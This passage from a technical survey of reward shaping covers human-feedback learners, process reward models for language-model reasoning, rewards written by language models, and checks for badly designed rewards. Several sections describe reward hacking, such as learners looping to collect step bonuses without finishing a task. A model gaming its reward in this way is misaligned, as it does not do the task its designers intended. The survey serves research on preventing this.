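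The trainers had originally taught a learner that considered only the next signal, and might have behaved differently with one that looked ahead. In the second experiment, people therefore trained learners that already used the discount factor being tested. Forty-two people trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The researchers randomly assigned them to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Each session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

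Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (*p* = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (*p* = 0.44). Some trainers adapted. One, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had much effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of signals contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of the sets in which punishment outweighed praise.

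A designer can reduce the problem without asking people to praise less. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, changed the task so that it continued after the learner reached the goal. Suppose a loop earns 0.5 per step and the 19-step route to the goal earns 0.6 per step, with γ = 0.99. If the episode ends at the goal, the route is worth about 10 and the loop 50. If the learner returns to the start and continues, repeating the route is worth 60, which is more than the loop.

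With this change, Knox and Stone trained what they describe as the first learner to look ahead successfully using only rewards from a person. However, it updated the values of all states equally often, which is impractical in large tasks. When they updated states near the learner more often than distant ones, the surplus of praise caused problems again, even in tasks that never ended.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's policy

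TAMER is designed to learn one fixed score for each action in each state. Its inventors already suspected that the trainer's scoring changes over time, because a trainer is likely to raise the standard as the learner improves.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback depends on a learner's earlier behaviour by asking people online to train a virtual dog in a grid world. The dog followed a script in which it improved to a mediocre level, stayed mediocre throughout, or declined to that level. Its final behaviour was the same in all three conditions, but people judged it more favourably when the dog had improved than when it had got worse.

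An advantage behaves similarly, because it compares an action with what the policy would usually do. In the corridor, going forward at Far has an advantage of about +0.65 for a robot that chooses by coin toss and 0 for one that always goes forward. A trainer who reports advantages would therefore praise the action at first and stop once the robot always goes forward, even if the trainer's view of the task stayed the same.

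MacGlashan and colleagues built this reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH raises the probability of the recent action in proportion to the trainer's feedback, or lowers it if the feedback is negative. Weighting changes by an action's advantage is a standard way to increase a policy's expected return, so if people report advantages, the learner converges to a local optimum. In a demonstration, a wheeled robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes.

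However, the surplus of praise that Knox and Stone found is hard to explain if people report exact advantages. Advantages average to zero over a policy's own choices in a state, so praise and punishment should roughly balance. A trainer who compares the learner with its behaviour a few minutes ago would mostly praise an improving learner, which fits the dog experiment but can't explain the praise from the eight Tetris trainers whose learners played badly throughout. The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but not that its size equals the advantage.

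People may intend the numbers as signals rather than quantities. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two accounts of what teachers do. In the first, teachers choose rewards that will lead a reward-maximising learner to behave as they want. In the second, they use rewards to signal which behaviour they want and expect the learner to work out what they mean. Across three sets of experiments, people showed a strong bias toward signalling.

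A trainer who uses praise as a signal means "yes, that way" when praising a dog for stepping toward the door, and has no reason to check whether the dog could gain net reward by stepping back and repeating the step. A designer can use such signals to rank the actions in a state, but has little basis for adding them up over a whole episode.

### Correct steps and useful steps

The same question about what a score means arises when language models solve problems in writing. The model writes a chain of reasoning steps and then an answer, which a program checks. The native reward is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a long solution gets a single number at the end. In the terms used earlier, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action adds the next piece of text.

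A process reward model scores the intermediate steps in a language model's reasoning. If the instruction is "reward correct reasoning", each true step could score 1 and each false step 0. Another approach is to reward progress, meaning how much each step changes the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer.

Suppose a model is finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and from its current step it would reach the correct answer 40 per cent of the time. The designer can estimate this probability by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and measuring how often the answer is correct.

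| Next step | Chance before | Chance after | Correctness score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7¹⁰⁰ is an odd number" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| "7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "7⁴ leaves a remainder of 2" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The first two steps are both true, but only the second helps, because 7¹⁰⁰ = (7⁴)²⁵. Both get the same correctness score. If the learner adds up its correctness scores, ten more true but unhelpful remarks earn another 10 without making any progress, which is the positive circuits problem in written reasoning.

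Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) introduced this use of progress in *Rewarding Progress*. A step has no immediate reward and its effect on the text is certain, so the change in the chance of success is exactly the step's advantage under the policy that finishes the solution. They call that policy the prover and argue that it should differ from the model being trained. A prover that nearly always succeeds will recover from almost any mistake, and one that nearly always fails can't make use of a good step, so both would score all steps close to zero. A prover in between can be useful even if it is weaker than the model it helps to train.

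One study trained verifiers to predict progress. When they guided a search among possible solutions, the search was more than 8 per cent more accurate than with models that judge only the finished solution, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. Using predicted progress as a reward in training raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent and reached a given accuracy with between a sixth and a fifth of the samples.

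These gains depend on how the training method assigns the scores. From any point in a solution, all later progress adds up to the final outcome (1 or 0) minus the current chance of success, and that chance doesn't depend on which step the model writes next. Crediting each step with all later progress therefore makes the feedback less noisy, but on average the learner gets only a scaled-up version of the native reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credited each step with its own progress plus an estimate of how likely the model itself was to succeed after it. Like TAMER, their method treats the score as a judgment of one step and doesn't add up later scores.

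However, Ng and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. If a step helps the prover but leads the model being trained into an argument it can't finish, the progress score still rewards the step. The designer has to choose a prover close enough in ability to the model that such steps are rare.

### Judging the whole chain

A chain of reasoning can be badly organised even when most of its steps are sound. It may reopen settled questions or check the same result three times. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that process reward models tend to miss this because they judge steps too locally. They trained a "thinking reward model" that gives one score to an entire chain.

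To make the training data, they collected chains that had led to correct answers and used a large language model to compare them in pairs. The criteria were whether the steps were valid and concise, and whether the whole chain was coherent and free of needless detours. This produced 103,000 training pairs and about 1,500 test pairs.

On the test pairs, the thinking reward model agreed with the judge 88.6 per cent of the time. ReasonFlux-PRM, a 2025 model that scores steps, agreed on 62.5 per cent, and an older step scorer did no better than chance. The comparison favours the thinking reward model, because that model had learned from the same judge. Still, the results show that step scores can be poor predictors of which of two correct solutions a judge of the whole chain will prefer.

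Training results give a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with a reward for correct answers alone, and with each of the two scorers added to that reward in the same way. The table shows average percentage scores for two of the three models they trained.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and general reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, science and general reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
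|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 27.9 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| With ReasonFlux-PRM | 30.1 | 44.5 | 29.8 | 23.2 |
| With the thinking reward | 31.1 | 46.0 | 31.8 | 24.2 |

Both scorers helped, but the score for the whole chain helped more, beating ReasonFlux-PRM by between 1 and 2 percentage points in the table. These results don't test progress scores, since neither scorer measures the change in the chance of success.

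### A claim of policy invariance

Zhang and colleagues also claim that their reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The reward is

*r* = *r*ᵥ × (1 − α + α*q*),

where *r*ᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the thinking score converted to a number between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer therefore earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1 depending on the quality of the reasoning.

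Their argument treats the thinking score as the potential of each unfinished piece of text. Each new word or word fragment earns the usual difference between the new potential and the old one. They set the potential of the bare question to zero, so over a response of *T* steps the sum telescopes to γᵀ times the potential of the finished response, which is the bonus the response receives.

The proof needs that last term to be zero, for the reason Grześ's two-goal example showed, but here that term is the entire bonus. Chu's reward for language models has the same flaw. Its proof rearranges the Bellman equation in the standard way but doesn't set the potential of a finished response to zero.

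A small example disproves the claim. Suppose two responses are both correct, with thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Under the native reward each earns 1, so a policy that always writes the first and a policy that always writes the second are both optimal. Under the new reward the responses earn 0.98 and 0.86, so only the first policy is still optimal.

With this change, a correct answer still always earns more than a wrong one, but a language model with limited ability may have to trade accuracy against style. Suppose that α = 0.2, and that one policy answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with a thinking score of 0.1, while another answers correctly 80 per cent of the time with a score of 0.9. The first earns 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 on average and the second 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, so training would favour the less accurate policy. At this value of α, better-looking reasoning can offset the loss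 of up to a fifth of a policy's accuracy.

The proof has another gap. Its potential includes a factor for whether the final answer is correct, but an unfinished solution can still lead to a right or wrong answer, so this factor isn't a property of the current state. The main part of the proof then omits the factor.

Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee that shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but it would also remove the benefit. The response receives a single reward at the end, and the bonus in that reward comes entirely from the leftover potential. Zhang and colleagues want to reward some correct solutions more than others, and they argue in their second theoretical argument that doing so improves training. Rewarding correct solutions unequally changes which policies are best.

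Their training method can make this preference stronger than one would expect from α. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, a right answer and a wrong answer end up with +1 and −1. Two right answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.86 also end up with +1 and −1, because the division removes the scale. When every response in a group is correct, the thinking score alone determines which ones training reinforces, and a smaller α would not weaken this effect.

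In a separate project, *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much of a language model's response remains to be written. Its output is close to −1 when much remains and rises toward 0 near the end. They propose using this prediction as a potential and setting it to zero when the response is complete, which meets the condition at the end. The shaping then leaves the ranking of responses to a question unchanged, whereas a direct penalty for length would make a short wrong answer more attractive relative to a long correct one.

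With γ = 0.99, a state with 100 word fragments still to come has a potential of −0.63, and one with 50 has a potential of −0.39. A fragment that cuts the expected remainder from 100 to 50 therefore earns about 0.24, while one that only brings the end one fragment closer earns 0.01. The model gets this signal in the middle of the response. But a shortcut to a wrong answer would earn just as much, and only the native reward at the end would correct that.

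The proposal recommends freezing the predictor before training the language model, so that the potential doesn't change along with the policy. It reports no reinforcement learning experiments with this reward. The shaping could not help a method that gives each response a single total, as GRPO does in its basic form, because it adds the same amount to every response in the group, and subtracting the group's average removes that amount. To benefit from a potential that is safe at the end, the training method has to credit intermediate steps separately.

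## Rewards written by language and vision models

A designer can also give the sentence to a model and have it produce the numbers. The model can score how well the learner's behaviour matches the sentence, write a program that calculates the reward, or rate states so that the ratings serve as a potential. Each method saves the designer a lot of work, but a model can interpret "open the drawer" correctly without being able to estimate how much a particular arm movement improves the chance of opening it, which a shaping reward has to express.

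### Scoring behaviour against a sentence

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) to judge whether a player of Montezuma's Revenge was following an instruction. They cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write instructions for the clips. After removing the worst answers, they had 6,870 descriptions, such as "go left jumping once". The network learned to tell matching pairs of behaviour and description from mismatched ones.

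LEARN's input is the sentence and the fraction of time spent on each of the game's 18 actions. It does not include the screen. For the instruction "climb down the ladder", the calculation goes as follows:

1. The program works out what fraction of the learner's actions so far in the episode were "down", "left", "jump" and so on.
2. The network estimates the probability that these fractions match the sentence.
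3. The potential is this probability minus the probability of no match.
4. The shaping reward is the usual difference in potential.

If pressing "down" raises the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0 to 0.4. With γ = 0.99, the learner receives a shaping reward of about 0.4.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed place. Over 500,000 steps, learners with the language reward completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without it. They report this as a 60 per cent gain, although the figures give 69 per cent. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one. For that task, one description was "go down the rope and to the bottom", but the reward rose more with how often the learner chose "right" and "left" than with how often it chose "down".

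Action counts are a poor measure of progress. A learner that presses "down" where there is no ladder raises its score as much as one that is climbing. The counts also ignore order, so "jump, then go left" looks the same as "go left, then jump". After 100 actions, one more action changes any fraction by at most one percentage point, so feedback on single actions weakens as the episode continues. Goyal and colleagues claim that their shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but their formula does not set the potential to zero where an episode ends.

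*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020), the successor to LEARN, replaced action counts with images from three cameras filming a simulated robot arm as it did tasks such as pressing a button or opening a window. The network's new prediction target was 0.5 halfway through a recording that matched the sentence and 1 at the end. For a mismatched recording, the targets were −0.5 and −1. The prediction served directly as the potential, so the potential measured how much of the task was done as well as whether the behaviour fitted the words.

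They tested the language reward on 16 arrangements of objects in which a hand-designed reward had clearly beaten a reward for success alone. Adding the language reward to the hand-designed one raised the average number of completed episodes from 79 to 127. A version trained only to output "match" or "no match", without information about progress, reached 102, which was not significantly better than the hand-designed reward alone. This suggests that the progress information mattered, although the two versions were not tested directly against each other. The progress information came from recordings of learners that had already solved the same 13 kinds of task with hand-designed rewards.

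### Writing the reward as code

Large language models made it possible to do without the recordings. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and an outline, in Python code, of the simulated environment's objects, their properties and the available functions. GPT-4 then wrote a function that calculated a reward at every step. If the function crashed, GPT-4 used the error message to correct the code, which cut the error rate from 10 per cent to nearly zero.

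A standard algorithm trained on the reward GPT-4 had written, and a person could then watch a video of the learned behaviour and comment in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues gave these comments themselves, without looking at the code. When a four-legged robot had learned to "lie down" the wrong way up, GPT-4 used a comment about its torso to write a reward that fixed the problem. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100 per cent when GPT-4 had seen an expert's reward for another task before writing its first draft. Comments helped less when the first draft was poor.

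On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those from expert-written rewards, even though the training settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person's comments with automatic search:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
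2. A learner trains on each of them, and a separate task score measures how well it does the actual task.
3. The program takes the best function and lists how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function and this list, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, and tried up to 400 reward functions for each task.

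In their published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A later version replaced that term with exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 on contact and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1, and gave it a weight of 0.3.

The later version also contained an "angular velocity penalty". If the object's rotation speed exceeds 0.5, the function subtracts 0.2 × exp(−5 × excess). The penalty is 0.19 for an excess of 0.01 but only 0.001 for an excess of 1, so it almost disappears when the object spins fast. The formula does nearly the opposite of the sensible idea its name describes. The search can keep such a term because it selects whole reward functions by their results and does not check each part against its name.

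Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, because their breakdown lists 24 tasks (83 per cent) on which Eureka did *at least as well* as the experts. They also compared the best reward from a large search with a single published reward for each task. However, the training settings had again been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

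Without such tests, a language model can overlook whether a target is within a robot's reach. Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, asked a language model to write code that chose target positions for objects, for instance so that three cubes would form a right-angled triangle. Most failures occurred because the target was out of the robot arm's reach.

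### When small bonuses outweigh the task

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined why generated rewards go wrong. Most of their tasks were small grid worlds where the learner must find keys, open doors and reach goals. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the reward functions. They found two common kinds of failure.

The more damaging problem, called reward flooding, occurs when small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for the task. One reward function for a key-and-door task gave 0.02 for each forward step. The learner walked in circles, collecting a high total reward, but succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

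The discount factor in these experiments was 0.99, so a learner that goes forward on three steps out of four and never finishes collects a discounted return of 0.02 × 0.75/(1 − 0.99) = 1.5. If finishing is worth 1, the learner does better by walking past the goal, even when standing next to it. A time limit hardly helps, because the learner collects about 95 per cent of the 1.5 within 300 steps.

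A bonus that the learner can collect only once avoids this build-up, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route is best. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 for picking up an unneeded key is worth a detour of about 20 steps. Their generated rewards were not potential-based, so nothing later cancelled these bonuses.

The other common failure was reward code that did not match the environment, for example because it used the wrong number for an action or read a field that did not exist. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the actions and fields. A few rewards were also too small to have much effect.

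### Refining the code

Wang and colleagues try to repair these faults with a few short training runs. A learner first trains for 500 episodes on the generated reward. If its average shaped reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, the program warns the model that the learner may be collecting rewards without doing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then rewrites the function. After up to three rounds of this, a new learner trains for 3,000 episodes.

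The table shows average success rates, in per cent, over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | Refined | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (key, door, goal) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor (key and corridor) | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap (avoiding lava) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms (finding the way) | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

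Refined rewards did much better than first drafts on the first two tasks, but on the last two the learner did best without any shaping. The results for DoorKey also varied greatly between drafts. A separate test used five random seeds for each of five drafts, and the choice of draft accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success. The same model, given the same sentence, can therefore write a reward that lets the learner solve the task or one that does not.

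The refined rewards benefited from more training episodes, attempts and advice, and several further tests were designed to separate these effects. The first draft's success rate on DoorKey stayed at about 58 per cent when it was given the extra episodes. When the model could rewrite its function but saw only the success rate and average reward, success reached 69 per cent on DoorKey and 12 per cent on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common mistakes, without any warning about the particular function, raised these figures to 88 and 71 per cent. The full method scored higher still, but not significantly.

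Much of the benefit may therefore come from the list of mistakes, which a designer can give the model before it writes anything. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving three models the list and a full description of the environment from the start:

| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
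| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences between first drafts and refined versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small Eureka-style search with the same numbers of Haiku requests and training episodes did at least as well as refinement on both tasks. Diagnosing faults may help some models on some tasks, but these results do not show that it works better than a good prompt or a search.

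A diagnosis can also make the reward worse. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks are never counted as complete. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model kept removing parts of the reward that worked. Basing the warnings on the trend in returns stopped these false alarms but did not produce a reliable improvement.

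### Turning comparisons of pictures into a potential

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method, which learns a potential from a model's judgments of pictures, does not require the model to choose any numbers. For the task "open the drawer", it works like this:

1. The program picks two images at random from the learner's experience and shows them to a vision-language model, together with the goal.
2. The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then chooses the first, the second or neither.
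3. A separate network learns a score *r* for each image, such that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 2 is e^(*r*₁)/(e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)).
4. The program converts each score into a potential, Φ = 0.9/(1 + e^(−*r*)), and sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

Suppose the first image shows a drawer half open and has a score of 1.2, and the second shows it closed and has a score of 0.2. The network predicts that the model will choose the first image 73 per cent of the time. The potentials are 0.69 and 0.49, so with γ = 0.99, moving from the closed drawer to the half-open one earns a shaping reward of about 0.19.

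The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, a limit from their earlier work. Whenever the potential changes, the program also recalculates the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The network can learn from the preferences which states are better, but it learns little about *how much* better. If the model always prefers a drawer open two centimetres to one open one centimetre, training pushes their scores far apart, even if the difference in value is tiny. Adding the same number to every score also changes the potentials but not the predicted preferences.

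Müller and Kudenko used two fairly small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. They counted a preference as correct if it favoured the image closer to the goal by distance, so even perfect agreement would not have guaranteed accurate values. The models agreed with the correct preference between 48 and 75 per cent of the time, while always choosing the image in the same position would have given 49.5 per cent. On four tasks, the larger model chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, regardless of which image came second.

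Learning was still faster than with the native reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the preferences were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, it was also faster than with a human-designed reward. Adding the learned score directly to the native reward, as an earlier method does, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks where the preferences were better than chance. When the score is used as a potential instead, it cannot mislead the learner permanently. Each result came from only five training runs.

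Müller and Kudenko measured the effect of accuracy by replacing the model with a simulated judge that made a fixed proportion of mistakes. They ran a door-opening task 20 times for each setting. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, with gains from about 60 per cent accuracy upward. But even with a judge that was always wrong, the robot started slowly and eventually did better than it did without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may have helped the robot explore. Doing better than an unshaped learner is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgments are correct.

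### Asking a language model for the potential directly

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes asking a language model for a number instead of a preference. The model first breaks the task into subgoals. During training, it receives the current subgoal and a short description of the state, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how close the learner is to completing the subgoal. This number, multiplied by a constant, is the potential. If the constant is 1, γ = 0.99 and the number rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the learner approaches a key, the learner earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 ≈ 0.29.

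The paper claims that the model's numbers don't change which policies are best, however wrong the numbers are, as long as they are bounded. The proof works while the learner keeps the same subgoal and the task never ends, but it has a gap when the subgoal changes. Suppose the potential for "pick up the key" is 1 when the learner picks it up, and the potential for the next subgoal, "open the door", is 0.2. The reward for picking up the key includes γ × 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so the learner keeps a bonus of about 0.8 for completing the subgoal.

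If the plan contains an unnecessary subgoal, this bonus can make a detour worthwhile. The method's planner, a 14-billion-parameter model, often included such subgoals in its plans for 20 grid-world tasks. On average, about five of the eight subgoals in each plan matched nothing in a plan written by a person. Using the potential for the *new* subgoal in the first term would repair the shaping formula.

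The proof also leaves out the condition that the potential must be zero where an episode ends. The paper checks its claim on a task with three states in a row. Moving to the last state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, staying at the start gives −0.1 per step, and γ = 0.9. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials tested. But a potential of −20 at the end and zero elsewhere would change it, because moving to the end would return 0.9 × (1 − 18) = −15.3, while staying at the start forever would return −1. The model's own numbers cannot be negative, but positive ones can also change the best policy in a task with several endings, as in Grześ's example.

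The method's training experiment ran with the shaping switched off, because asking the model for about two numbers per step would have taken weeks on the available computer. It therefore provides no evidence that the shaping speeds up learning. The experiment tested only the subgoals, in three short runs on a key-and-door task. The learner succeeded in 9 per cent of episodes with subgoals and 28 per cent without them, but the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

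The learner also never got past its first subgoal. The program recognised a completed subgoal by phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door", but the model had written instructions such as "Turn left to face east again".

### Value information or restated words

Müller and Kudenko describe a comparison by Klissarov and colleagues (2025) of several ways to get rewards from language models. Learning from a model's preferences worked best, although the resulting rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Generated code matched the task better than measures of similarity between a state and a sentence, but it needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. Without examples to learn from, the models were unreliable at predicting how an environment would respond to actions.

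A model with this weakness can still list sensible reward terms, such as distance, contact and speed. It is less likely to weight them well, because the right weights depend on what the learner can do next. In Eureka, most of the information about weights could come from the hundreds of training runs, since the search kept the weights that led to higher task scores. Such a search needs enough computing power to train a policy on every candidate reward, and a task score that can distinguish one bad policy from another.

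The first drafts by newer models are the best evidence that models can also supply some value information themselves. On KeyCorridor, Claude Opus 5's first drafts, written without any feedback from training, led to a success rate of 84 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the hand-written reward. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered these grid worlds in their training data. One hand-written reward is also a limited standard for what people can do.

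The type of task may also explain part of this success. In DoorKey and KeyCorridor, the description names stages that the learner must complete in order, so a reward that restates it, with a one-time bonus for each stage, already ranks many states correctly by value. FourRooms has no such stages, and the value of a square depends on where the walls and doorways are. Haiku's drafts and the hand-written reward both did worse than no shaping there, and Wang and colleagues did not try the newer models on that task.

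## Checking the reward before and during training

People who write rewards by hand often make mistakes that simple arithmetic would reveal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, spend an hour building an agent for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

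The right policy was optimal under 83 per cent of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. The main cause was that most participants (83 per cent) chose each number by asking how good the state was. One of them chose a sensible-sounding ranking of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which can earn up to 60 in an episode without eating. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add up. Almost all participants (97 per cent) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the native reward.

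These rates come from one small task, but designers can check for the same mistake in any task by adding up the rewards over whole episodes before training.

### Ranking four trips with a cup

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests listing the outcomes that matter, giving each a weight, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer would. He says that looking for mismatches between the two rankings is the most powerful way he knows to find faults in a reward.

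Suppose a robot must carry a full cup to a table 4 metres away. The episode ends when it puts the cup on the table, drops it or runs out of time. The reward has three terms:

- 10 for putting the cup on the table
- −5 times the fraction of the water spilled
- 2 for each metre nearer to the table, and −2 for each metre away

The first two terms are the native reward and the third is shaping. The designer imagines four episodes and ranks them from best to worst before calculating their undiscounted returns.

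| Episode, from best to worst | Return with 2 per metre | Return with 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers a full cup | 18 | 14 |
| Delivers the cup with a quarter spilled | 16.75 | 12.75 |
| Stands still with a full cup | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the cup after 3 metres and spills everything | 1 | −2 |

With a progress weight of 2 per metre, the last two episodes are ranked in the wrong order. A robot that can't yet deliver the cup would learn to hurry forward and drop it. Halving the weight corrects the ranking. A spill penalty above 6 would too, but that would change the native reward to accommodate a hint.

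The check covers only the episodes that the designer thought of. A progress weight of 1.5 also gives the right order for these four, but a robot that drops the cup after 3.9 metres would then earn 5.85 − 5 = 0.85, which again beats standing still. The designer should therefore imagine the highest-reward version of each failure. Here that is a drop right beside the table, which scores worse than standing still only if the weight is below 1.25. Turning the progress term into a proper potential would remove the problem at any weight.

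The designer should repeat the calculation with the learner's discount factor. Suppose the progress weight is 1, the robot acts ten times a second and γ = 0.99. Knox calculates that a reward then loses nine-tenths of its value in about 23 seconds. A careful 40-second delivery returns about 1.2, while a hurried 10-second delivery that spills a quarter of the water returns about 5. Even with γ = 0.999, the hurried delivery returns more.

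### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards fail this check too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving and could calculate whole-episode returns for nine of the papers' rewards. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 on each of four steps for progress and loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0.

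A harder version of the check accounts for chance. The designer uses the returns for a safe outcome, a success and a failure to calculate how often the robot must succeed for an attempt to match the safe outcome on average. With the repaired cup reward, success returns 14, a drop after 3 metres returns −2 and standing still returns 0. The break-even success rate is 1 in 8, so trying has a higher expected return than standing still even if the robot drops nearly seven cups out of eight.

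To require nine successes in ten, the designer would have to raise the spill penalty to 129. But then delivering the cup with a quarter spilled would return about −18, far worse than standing still. No positive values of the three weights satisfy both requirements, so the designer needs a separate penalty for dropping the cup.

By the same calculation, none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such drivers do would still score higher by driving than by not driving. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

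A heavy crash penalty may teach an unskilled learner never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

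(*P* − *Q*)/√((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)).

*P* is the number of pairs of episodes that the person and the reward put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The four cup trips make six pairs, and the first version of the reward puts one in the opposite order to the person's, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The repaired version scores 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the compared episodes have the same starting conditions and any episode that ends has a final potential of zero.

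The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners, using the task with food and water. In each round, the participants saw two rewards and a ranking of 12 episodes, and had to choose the reward that fitted the ranking better. They chose the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent of the time with it. Adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95 per cent. However, the researchers ranked the episodes by the task's own performance measure, so the study does not show how well the score works when a person's ranking contains mistakes.

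In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a harder task, a simulated moon landing. All of them could see 15 pairs of episodes, with the return of each episode and which one a human expert preferred, but only six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on those six participants' final rewards reached the landing pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for landers trained on the other five participants' rewards.

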